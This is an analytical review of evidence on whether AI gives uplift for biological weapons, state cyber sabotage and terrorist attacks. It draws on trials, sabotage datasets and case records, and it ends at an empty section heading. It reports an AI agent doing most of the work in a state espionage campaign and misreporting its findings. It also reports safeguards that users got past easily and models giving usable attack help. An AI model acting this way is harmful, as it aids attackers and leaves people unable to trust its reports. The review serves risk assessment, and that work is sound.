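*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems that can be solved entirely at a computer. It reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the beginners.

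Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had some training in science and programming and typically did one long problem each. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain an effect this large.

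The models were largely the same ones that Active Site's participants used, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models can't be the main reason AI multiplied accuracy by about four in one study and success by perhaps 1.4 in the other. One likely reason is that laboratory work takes manual skill. Another is that a question on a screen contains most of the information the model needs, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it. Even without laboratory work, people didn't get the full benefit of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them.

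A trial on hacking suggests that manual skill isn't the whole explanation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the UK institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI, worked through simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, and differences between the groups in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

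On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among beginners and 5 points among people with technical training. It helped beginners most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people enough grounding or motivation to carry on. Active Site's participants also got further with AI but didn't finish more often. Hacking requires no dexterity, so part of the difficulty in both trials may be that a long task gives a beginner many chances to go wrong.

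Refusals also slowed people down in the hacking trial, where half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. By contrast, 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting the biological information they wanted despite the safeguards. In both trials, people did the work themselves with advice from an AI assistant. The state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 instead handed most of the work to an AI agent, so we can learn little from trials of assistants about what agents can do.

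### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

The argument that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons has four premises: the work requires unwritten know-how, it takes a long time to acquire, a weapon is impossible without it, and AI cannot supply it. Critics dispute each premise.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the idea that the know-how cannot be written down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, explains that they divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that AI models may be able to give guidance on each in words. Their argument is persuasive for knowledge that experts leave unspoken because nobody has asked, but less so for physical skill. The British physicists who learned the Soviet sapphire trick had it explained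 to them on the first day and still needed about a year of practice.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a 2026 SecureBio paper by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues, disputes the claim that laboratory skill takes years to learn. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers both routine handling and the judgement of a veteran scientist. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

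They argue that the basic skills come quickly because training material is widely available, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. They also point to how many people learn these skills, including the 131,500 who received American degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. But most of those graduates had teachers, so the figure shows that the skills are easy to teach, not that people can easily learn them alone.

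Active Site's trial provides better evidence because its participants had no teachers. In the handling task, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, 55% of the participants with only the internet succeeded. That supports Jia and colleagues. But most beginners failed the other core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do.

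Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to harm requires only foundational skills, so a lack of expert judgement would not protect anyone. This premise matters most and is the hardest to test, because no ethical trial could settle it. If they are right, the long apprenticeships in the Soviet and American programmes reflect what armies needed and don't show that terrorists would need the same training. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons is evidence against their claim, but the cult managed its work so badly that a better-run group might have succeeded.

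Brent and McKelvey use a different historical case, Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who taught himself from online sources to build the bomb he used in 2011. He had to solve problems that his sources did not cover, and they judge his work to have been more complex than the biological work that worries governments. But they chose an attacker who succeeded, and others failed despite having more training. The plotters whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 included a trained doctor. Aum's record also suggests that skill in chemistry is a poor guide to skill in biology. Breivik also managed without AI. If persistence and the internet were already enough, the barrier was lower than people thought, so AI has less of it left to remove.

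Brent and McKelvey conclude from conversations with models from late 2024 that these could already give meaningful help with the missing know-how. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, says that language models can help users substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Both are judgements about what models can say, whereas Active Site measured what people managed to do with newer models and found a modest effect at best. The sceptics were therefore closer to the truth about mid-2025, but the reanalysis suggests that their explanation was partly wrong, because some of what people lacked was correct advice rather than manual skill.

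If Jia and colleagues are right that people learn handling quickly and judgement slowly, whether the barrier lasts depends mostly on how good AI's judgement becomes. Better advice would do little for someone with poor handling skills, but a few weeks of practice might help.

### Putting experts' unspoken knowledge into words

Experts often cannot explain how they decide what to do. AI could get around this by studying what they do instead of asking them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

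Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short exchanges in which a pupil made a mistake, together with the replies of a novice tutor and an expert teacher, and asked it to write out the steps that experts follow when they respond. Earlier researchers had produced a similar guide by interviewing four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them one of the guides or none, and asked each person to respond to five pupils' mistakes. About 90 people received each version.

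On a ten-point scale, novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below experts, and those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 points below. Novices with the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from real exchanges scored 0.09 points above the experts, well within the margin of error. A guide that the model wrote without seeing any exchanges was no better than the one from the interviews, so the improvement came from the record of experts' behaviour, not the model's general knowledge.

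The best guide mainly improved the tone of novices' replies. Their replies were more caring than those of novices with the interview guide, but not significantly more useful to the pupil. The model had identified two habits of experts, acknowledging a pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, which appeared in the interview guide only among many other options. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against those of experienced tutors.

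The experiment supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument, because AI put into words something that experts had failed to explain well. But Cho and colleagues did not test any manual skill. Tutoring by text, unlike laboratory work, leaves a complete written record of what the expert did, and readers of a written guide to laboratory work would still need to practise.

### Older trials and newer models

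Every model named in these trials dates from 2025 or earlier. Good trials take a long time, and AI companies released four new leading models while Active Site's was running. One of its co-authors, writing for METR, says the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and cost $1.9 million. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, and warns that they could underestimate AI's effect if participants are slow to learn to use it.

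After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have tended to exceed such forecasts. The same may happen in the laboratory, but the forecasters' previous prediction there was too high.

Tests of newer models without human users suggest that their judgement is still uneven. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes a test that the company Gamow Labs published in September 2026, built from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent sees the records a laboratory had at the time and must choose the next experiment. The researchers grade its choice against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory actually decided. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra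 and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

Some of the answers that lost marks may have been sensible, since a laboratory's own decision is not always the best one. Still, knowing the facts without seeing which ones matter is close to what people mean by inexperience. Models may improve at this quickly. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data, and described improvements over an earlier model and areas where models still fall short.

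Trials have also focused on beginners. A mid-2026 literature review found no laboratory trial that measured uplift among experts. According to the METR article, such trials are substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### How far laboratory robots have come

A robot that could do the handling would remove the need for manual skill. In mid-2026 the physical part of an experiment still fell "almost entirely to a human operator at the bench", according to Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *LabVLA*. They write that robots learn mostly from recordings of household and tabletop tasks, which rarely include laboratory instruments or transparent liquids. Laboratory work also demands finer control. Their own system outperformed the alternatives they compared it with, but they tested it in simulation.

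*LabApprentice* (2026) describes experiments in which, by November, Claude Opus 5.5 was writing and running the programs that controlled a robot and laboratory instruments. People designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each step had met its criteria. The AI had taken over skilled programming work, but it still depended on people who knew how to work in a laboratory.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report on the same imbalance among professional scientists. The report, by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

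## What restrains states that already have the means of sabotage?

States can train or hire the skilled people most terrorist groups lack, but they also do far less damage than they could. The United States drew up a plan to damage infrastructure across Iran if talks over the country's nuclear programme failed, but never carried it out. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, says the United States could cause a lot of harm if it wanted to, though outsiders know little about what this plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, would have achieved.

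Four things hold such a state back: fear of what the victim will do in return, the risk that the victim finds out who was responsible, the loss of secret access once an attack has used it, and doubt that sabotage achieves its aim. A simple inequality shows how they fit together. A state that weighed them calmly would attack only if

$$pB > C + aR + L$$

Here $B$ is what the state would gain if the sabotage achieved its aim, and $p$ is the chance that it does. On the other side, $C$ is the cost of the operation, $a$ is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and responds, $R$ is the harm the response would do, and $L$ is the value of the access the attack uses up. The inequality helps show which restraint a new technology affects, although leaders don't calculate like this and nobody could supply the numbers.

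### Retaliation, exposure and lost access

Sabotage appeals to states largely because victims rarely respond with war. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* notes that member governments do not usually count covert action as an armed attack. CSIS quotes a 2024 Norwegian intelligence assessment that concluded Russia would make any sabotage hard to trace, partly to avoid triggering Article 5. Fear of retaliation may therefore limit how much damage a state does without stopping it from attacking.

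The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a related conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), a study of the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. He argued that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact, presumably because a state with no fear of open conflict could simply use its armed forces. This contradicted many analysts, who believed that anonymity freed hackers from the fear of retaliation. Smeets's account of the Stuxnet decision fits Lindsay's argument. Barack Obama, who inherited the programme from George W. Bush, worried about whether it was legal, but it offered an alternative to both more diplomacy and an Israeli bombing raid.

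To avoid retaliation, a state can hide its identity or hide the attack itself. Stuxnet's makers tried to hide the attack. The damage looked like a series of accidents, and Iran dismissed some of its scientists for incompetence.

This kind of secrecy is hard to recover once lost. A victim that discovers an intrusion can remove the malware and fix the weakness that let it in. Smeets adds that the attacker also loses the element of surprise, because Iranian engineers who saw centrifuges fail today would immediately suspect hackers. An attacker who has spent years getting into a system therefore has a reason to save that access for something important.

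Law restrains some states much more than others. In Germany and the Netherlands, military hackers need a parliamentary mandate. Smeets says that units barred from operating in peacetime struggle to recruit, train and keep good people. Some NATO units have never carried out a real attack. Russia accepts more risk and has fewer legal constraints, so its hackers have had years of practice.

### The subversive trilemma

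In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, also of ETH Zurich, explains why even experienced hackers often disappoint the governments that employ them. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting a system's weaknesses to turn it against its owner. Spies who subvert institutions and hackers who subvert computers both have to find a weakness in something other people designed, get in unnoticed, and stay unnoticed until the attack.

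He judges an operation by three qualities. *Speed* is how soon the operation has an effect after work on it begins. *Intensity* combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects. *Control* is the attacker's command over the target system and the consequences. Improving one tends to make the other two worse. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study their target, so they make more mistakes. Those who want a bigger effect must get into more systems, or more sensitive ones, where someone is more likely to notice them. Those who want tight control need long preparation and must limit how far the damage spreads.

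Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Researchers attribute four of them to Sandworm, a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU most likely sponsored the fifth as well. He chose Ukraine as a place where the trilemma should have been weakest, because Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions and Ukrainian industry used a lot of Russian technology.

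| Operation | Development time | Effect | What limited it | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference, 2014 | 3 months | Election commission's computers down for up to 20 hours | Officials restored them before the vote | Negligible |
| First power cut, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity | Staff restored power within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Second power cut, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without electricity | Staff restored power in 75 minutes | Negligible |
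| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 Ukrainian computers disabled | Malware spread to 65 countries, including Russia | Measurable |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Attackers deliberately restricted its spread | Negligible |

The election hackers had to hurry because Ukraine called the vote unexpectedly, and they overlooked the commission's backups. The first power cut took much longer to prepare and still nearly failed. All the affected companies had detected the intruders months earlier but done nothing, so the hackers succeeded more through luck than stealth. They then spent another year developing an attack that could, in theory, have done lasting physical damage, but it failed because of a basic mistake.

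NotPetya is the only one of the five with a large effect, reducing Ukraine's GDP in 2017 by about 0.5%. But its makers could not predict where it would spread, and it damaged companies around the world, including Russia's state oil company. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six GRU officers. Russia wanted Ukraine to turn away from the European Union, but Ukraine did not.

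These cases fit the trilemma, but five operations by one country against another are a small test. The theory is also easy to satisfy, since almost any disappointing operation will have been slow, weak or poorly controlled. An attack that was fast, severe and well controlled would count against it, and Maschmeyer found none. His ratings of the operations also depend heavily on judgement. He counts BadRabbit as well controlled because it did not spread by itself, yet 65% of its victims were in Russia, a strange result for a Russian operation against Ukraine.

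He also found no case in which hackers gained speed but lost both intensity and control. There may have been some during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Smeets describes an unprecedented number of data-destroying programs in the first months, many of them simple, made quickly and used once. He believes that hacking later became more useful as support for conventional forces than as a weapon on its own.

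Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer had left out several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking becomes less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, the trilemma restrains a state most in a crisis, when it has the strongest motive to attack.

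People with access to secret results also disagree. Smeets recalls that Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, thought American cyber operations against ISIS had achieved little, while some generals considered them highly effective. Some of those generals were responsible for the operations, so they had a reason to rate them well.

### The organisation behind Stuxnet

Stuxnet avoided most of the mistakes that Sandworm made, but at great expense. The United States and Israel, which allegedly ran the operation, took about five years to develop it. They built a replica of part of the Iranian plant and tested their code on centrifuges from Libya. The work required nuclear specialists as well as hackers, and a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped collect intelligence on the Iranian centrifuges. Lawyers reviewed the plans, and the US president had to approve them. Even so, the malware escaped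 from the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The largest expense was intelligence. Much of what engineers know about running industrial machinery is tacit, so hackers cannot steal it from a computer and somebody has to get it from people, which is slow and dangerous.

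Slayton does not conclude that the operation was a waste, because both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at much more than they spent attacking or defending it. High costs will therefore not deter a state that cares enough about its aim, but they do limit which states can try. Lindsay thinks such operations slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that preparing them is harder than most people suppose.

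More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) argues that their most important asset is people. Besides hackers, a cyber force needs linguists, lawyers, analysts who understand the target country, and strategists who can explain what an attack is meant to achieve. An attack could successfully wipe an Iranian oil company's data, for example, without changing Iran's foreign policy.

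Governments usually want an operation to have a specific effect at a specific time without damaging anyone else. In the interview, Smeets compares this to stealing a handbag from one particular car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon. He contrasts it with walking down a dark street and taking a handbag from any parked car, which needs little more than a hammer. The difference in difficulty helps to explain why hacking for profit is so common while major sabotage by hackers is rare.

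### Sabotage in Europe since 2022

Since invading Ukraine, Russia has carried out a sabotage campaign across Europe that mostly requires no such expertise. Much of it is arson and vandalism. StratNews Global, summarising research by Charlie Edwards and Nate Seidenstein, reports a dramatic rise in the frequency of attacks and the range of targets. The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. CSIS lists attacks and plots with physical effects, each supported by at least three credible sources. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates a dataset that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a wider tally that includes cyberattacks, espionage and suspicious drone flights.

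| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Physical attacks and plots in Europe | 2022 | 3 |
| | | 2023 | 12 |
| | | 2024 | 34 |
| ICCT | Incidents that it links to Russia | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |
| The Moscow Times | Suspected Russian incidents of many kinds | One year, to early 2026 | More than 120 |
| ICCT, citing German authorities | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany alone | 2025 | 320 |

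Attribution explains part of the difference. AP's *Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe* notes that Russian involvement is often hard to prove and that the Kremlin denies any such campaign, although more governments now accuse Russia publicly. German authorities rarely identify the people behind the incidents they record. ACLED, which maps political violence, labels some events "suspected Russian activity" but lists the perpetrators as unidentified. Even careful work includes doubtful examples. CSIS's account of attacks on industry includes an explosion at a British arms factory, although it reports that the company found no evidence of sabotage.

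It is also too early to tell from the data whether the campaign is still growing or has started to shrink. ICCT's update added 41 incidents, but only 12 of them took place in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The other 29 were older cases that had only now come to light. ICCT says that the campaign has not abated and that the recent figures are probably too low, because many incidents become public only when an investigation ends.

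Most of the known attempts went ahead. The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, a summary of its findings, says the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%. American police, by comparison, have disrupted more than half of recent jihadist plots and attacks. The comparison is rough, since vandalism is much easier than mass murder and security services may keep some foiled plots secret. Attacks that went ahead did not always work. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment meant for Ukraine and failed to set it alight.

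### Paid recruits in place of trained officers

European governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officials between February 2022 and October 2024. CSIS thinks this partly explains why Russia turned to local recruits and criminals, though states used such people long before the expulsions. ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Nearly all acted for money. Only 26 were clearly pro-Kremlin, and most of those were also willing to take payment. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and eleven were under 18.

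About 90% of these recruits acted with at least one other person, although the press often calls them disposable agents and imagines each one working alone. Around half did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there for the job and left straight afterwards, which makes them harder to catch. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland and went straight back to Belarus. But in September 2025 Serbian police arrested eleven people over a series of provocations in France and Germany, including pigs' heads left outside mosques around Paris.

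Researchers know most about the people investigators identified, and a trained officer is presumably better at avoiding identification than a teenager hired for a small sum. The true share of professionals could therefore be higher than 5%. Professionals may also direct operations from Russia without appearing at the scene.

By hiring outsiders, Russia gains deniability but loses skill and control. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, says that using proxies makes Russian operations less professional, and easier to disrupt because proxies have no diplomatic immunity. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that criminals "do stuff for cash" and are unreliable. Many of the youngest recruits did not know whom they were working for, so Russia could not rely on their loyalty. Covert groups face the same security-control trade-off, but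 a state can absorb the loss of recruits and hire more.

### Why the restraints did not stop Russia

Fear of retaliation has not prevented Russia's sabotage campaign, but it seems to have limited the campaign's severity. CSIS notes that the attacks caused few casualties, which suggests that Russia wants to keep its costs low and its involvement deniable. Russia also appears to choose which countries it attacks. CSIS recorded no incidents in Hungary or Serbia, which gave Ukraine little help, while Poland tops ICCT's list with 31 incidents.

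This limit is not firm. Incendiary parcels caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Britain and Poland, and CSIS thinks they may have been a test for placing such devices on aircraft. A crash could have killed hundreds of people and forced NATO governments to respond. Either Russia's leaders accepted that risk or they had too little control over the operation to avoid it.

CSIS suggests that attacks increased partly because Russia faced so few consequences for them. Some European leaders avoided publicly blaming Russia for fear of making matters worse, and most of the response was defensive. CSIS wants NATO to punish Russia more severely, with tougher sanctions and covert operations of its own. Its explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Western aid to Ukraine was also growing in these years and gave Russia a stronger motive to attack. Opponents of a harsher response fear it would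 set off an escalation that neither side could contain.

Poor results did not stop Russia either. IISS's *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe’s Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concludes that Russia has so far failed in its main aim of destabilising European governments and weakening support for Ukraine, although Europe has struggled to deter it. CSIS warns that sabotage can backfire by making the victims more determined and more willing to spend on defence. In terms of the inequality, Russia may have expected only a small gain, $pB$, but an even smaller cost, because each attempt is cheap and the people who go to prison are foreigners.

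### What AI changes for a state

AI most clearly affects the cost of an operation, $C$. In September 2025, Claude did most of the technical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, which shows that software can already replace a good deal of skilled labour in hacking. Hackers spend months studying a target. If AI speeds this up, they could attack sooner or prepare more thoroughly in the same time. States with few linguists and analysts could gain more than the United States or Russia, which already have many. Smeets suspects that criminals now use AI to make sense of stolen files in languages they cannot read, though he says this is hard to prove.

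In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers keep control of large operations, but also to help defenders detect intrusions, so he thought the trilemma would probably remain. AI has improved enormously since then, and the espionage campaign strengthens his case that it helps attackers. His reasoning about the trade-offs still makes sense. A hacker with better tools can work faster with the same amount of control, but going faster than that would still mean losing some control. An attacker would also lose some control if an AI agent misreported what it had found, as Claude did.

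Smeets also expects AI to help both attackers and defenders at every stage of an operation, and he is ambivalent about the result. Some experts tell him that AI is already transforming how people find software flaws and may also transform how they repair them. Others think the best people will still need a long time to find the most valuable flaws. If attackers could easily replace lost access, they would have less reason to save access for later, and $L$ would fall. If defenders could find and repair flaws faster, attackers would lose access even without using it.

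AI helps less with the parts of Stuxnet that cost the most. According to Slayton, the attackers needed knowledge that was not in any file, so an AI agent could not have supplied it by reading an organisation's files quickly. An agent also cannot give legal or political approval unless a government lets it.

AI could also make proxies more useful, because hired hackers with capable tools would need less skill. The state would still have to worry about what they did with those tools. For physical sabotage, the European evidence suggests that a shortage of labour did not hold Russia back. Russia found plenty of people, and ICCT attributes their involvement to money, sympathy for Russia and old acquaintances, without mentioning AI.

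It is much less certain whether AI makes attackers harder to identify. Scholars who believe information technology has revolutionised conflict have long argued that it helps attackers stay anonymous, and AI could extend that effect. Investigators sometimes use an intruder's skill as a clue to their identity. Smeets says a hacker who moves around an industrial system like an experienced employee probably belongs to a team with rare expertise. If AI spread that expertise widely, the clue would be less useful and more countries would be plausible suspects.

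However, Maschmeyer expects AI to improve detection, and defenders who notice an attack early have more evidence. An AI company's records can also help identify attackers, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign, but a state that wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid an outside company's system. AI may therefore make it easier to identify careless attackers but harder to identify careful ones.

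Better evidence would not necessarily bring retaliation. European governments have often had good reason to suspect Russia and still responded mildly, so $a$ depends on political will as well as forensic skill. The size of the response, $R$, depends on how much harm the attack does and how the victim sees it. AI could make leaders bolder if they see sabotage as easy and deniable. It could also make them more cautious, because software that acts quickly and spreads widely might do more damage than they intended, as NotPetya did, and provoke a response they hoped to avoid.

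An example with invented numbers shows why this uncertainty matters more than the savings. Suppose that an operation costs 10 units, that the response would cost 200 with a 30% chance of happening, and that the lost access is worth 10:

$$10 + 0.3 \times 200 + 10 = 80$$

If AI halved the cost of the operation, the total would fall only to 75. If it also raised the chance of a response from 30% to 35%, the total would rise to 85, and the state would have more reason to hold back than before. For a state like Russia, which has learned to expect a mild response, $R$ is much smaller, so cutting the cost of the operation would reduce the total by a larger proportion.

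## What do recorded plots that used AI show?

The public record of AI in violent plots is short, and it mostly covers lone attackers and armed groups because state services seldom reveal how they use AI. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which monitors how terrorists use the internet, had documented more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. By comparison, Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), an annual survey of terrorism, counts 45 attacks and 486 arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone.

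*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a "notable rise" that year in plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. Broekaert and Webber keep a database of these cases. The plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and security, to picture the attack, and to get advice tailored to their plans.

A plot can be counted as linked to AI even if AI made little difference to it. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which tracks extremist media, spent three years collecting examples. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that they include the New Orleans truck attack of New Year's Day 2025. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the attacker wore smart glasses to scout the area. Including this attack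 in a tally of deaths linked to AI adds 14 that would probably have happened without it.

### Lone attackers who consulted chatbots

Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, examined three cases from the first half of 2025. In January, a man who had used AI in his planning died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas. In May, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to prepare a school stabbing and draft a manifesto. In June, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found that AI did not appear to provide an ability that would have been hard to get another way in any of these cases. It was also unclear whether at least two of them were terrorism.

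This conclusion is easiest to accept for the stabbing, because a knife attack doesn't require a chatbot's help. The two bombs are harder to judge because instructions were available long before chatbots, but a chatbot may have saved the men time or corrected their mistakes. To measure how much the chatbot helped, investigators would need to know how the same men would have managed with a search engine, and no public account includes that information.

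Other cases raise the same difficulty. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. *The Radicalization Pipeline We Are Not Talking About*, an article by the consultancy Redland Strategies, says chatbots were used extensively to prepare the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. In India, prosecutors allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon. The allegation does not show that ChatGPT gave him any information the videos lacked.

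The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is different because OpenAI had a warning. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the shooting. OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police, but the company did not.

### Why sceptics expect little change

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the source for the Delhi allegation, argues that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because they are short of money and people, and a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks over the past decade because they are cheap and dependable. A group considering a new method has to compare it with these.

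Earlier warnings about new technology give this view some support. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might strike with a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Some of the worst-affected countries also have little internet access. In Chad, about 13% of people were online in 2025.

CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to cause a large increase in sophisticated attacks. Amateurs often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and advice cannot fix all of these problems. Advanced operations also need trust and money.

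Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI much faster, especially for fraud. Both groups have access to the same free and simple tools, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the difference well. A better explanation may be that AI produces things criminals can sell or use to steal, such as convincing messages, fake images and computer code, while an attacker with a van or a knife has little use for these.

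Hacking cases support this explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual criminals and a lone political hacker attacking many victims at a time. Anthropic says this would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters breached one software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The 2025 espionage campaign showed only what a professional state group could do with AI agents. The newer cases are direct evidence that agents can replace skilled accomplices for much smaller attackers, at least when the whole crime takes place on computers.

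The Islamic State's advice on AI has been unimpressive so far. In June 2025 the magazine of its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The next issue suggested asking chatbots for ideas for a halal business, and neither issue discussed attacks. On the group's own chat server, supporters ask about explosives and malicious code, but Broekaert and Clarke saw more talk than evidence that anyone had acted on it. They do not find this very reassuring, because with earlier technologies supporters experimented clumsily first and the organisation later endorsed what worked.

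### Could better planning make ordinary attacks deadlier?

In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction and too little about guns and bombs. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and many of their attacks fail through incompetence. If AI reduced those failures, more people could die without any new kind of weapon.

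Brobst compares attacks of similar kinds. The Boston Marathon bombing and its aftermath killed 5 people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino mass shooting killed 14, while the Paris attacks of November 2015 killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The comparison supports Brobst's argument less than it seems to. By his own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from military training, which a manual or a chatbot does not replace. An organised team carried out the Paris attacks, while a married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting. The two deadlier attacks, Oklahoma City and Paris, therefore depended on practice or accomplices as well as information. Brobst's general point still holds, because even small improvements matter when thousands of people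 die each year. Kempkey and colleagues also expect AI planning, together with more capable agents, to raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but they stress that they are judging the direction of the change, not its size.

Tests show that the models can give usable help. Ingram's *The handler was the app* summarises a benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism put about 2,500 requests based on real cases to 27 leading models. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. About a third of the answers contained usable help beyond what a search engine would provide. The researchers sent only single requests in English, so a persistent user might get more. But they graded only the models' answers and did not test what people could do with them.

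### Boko Haram and a rocket programme in Yemen

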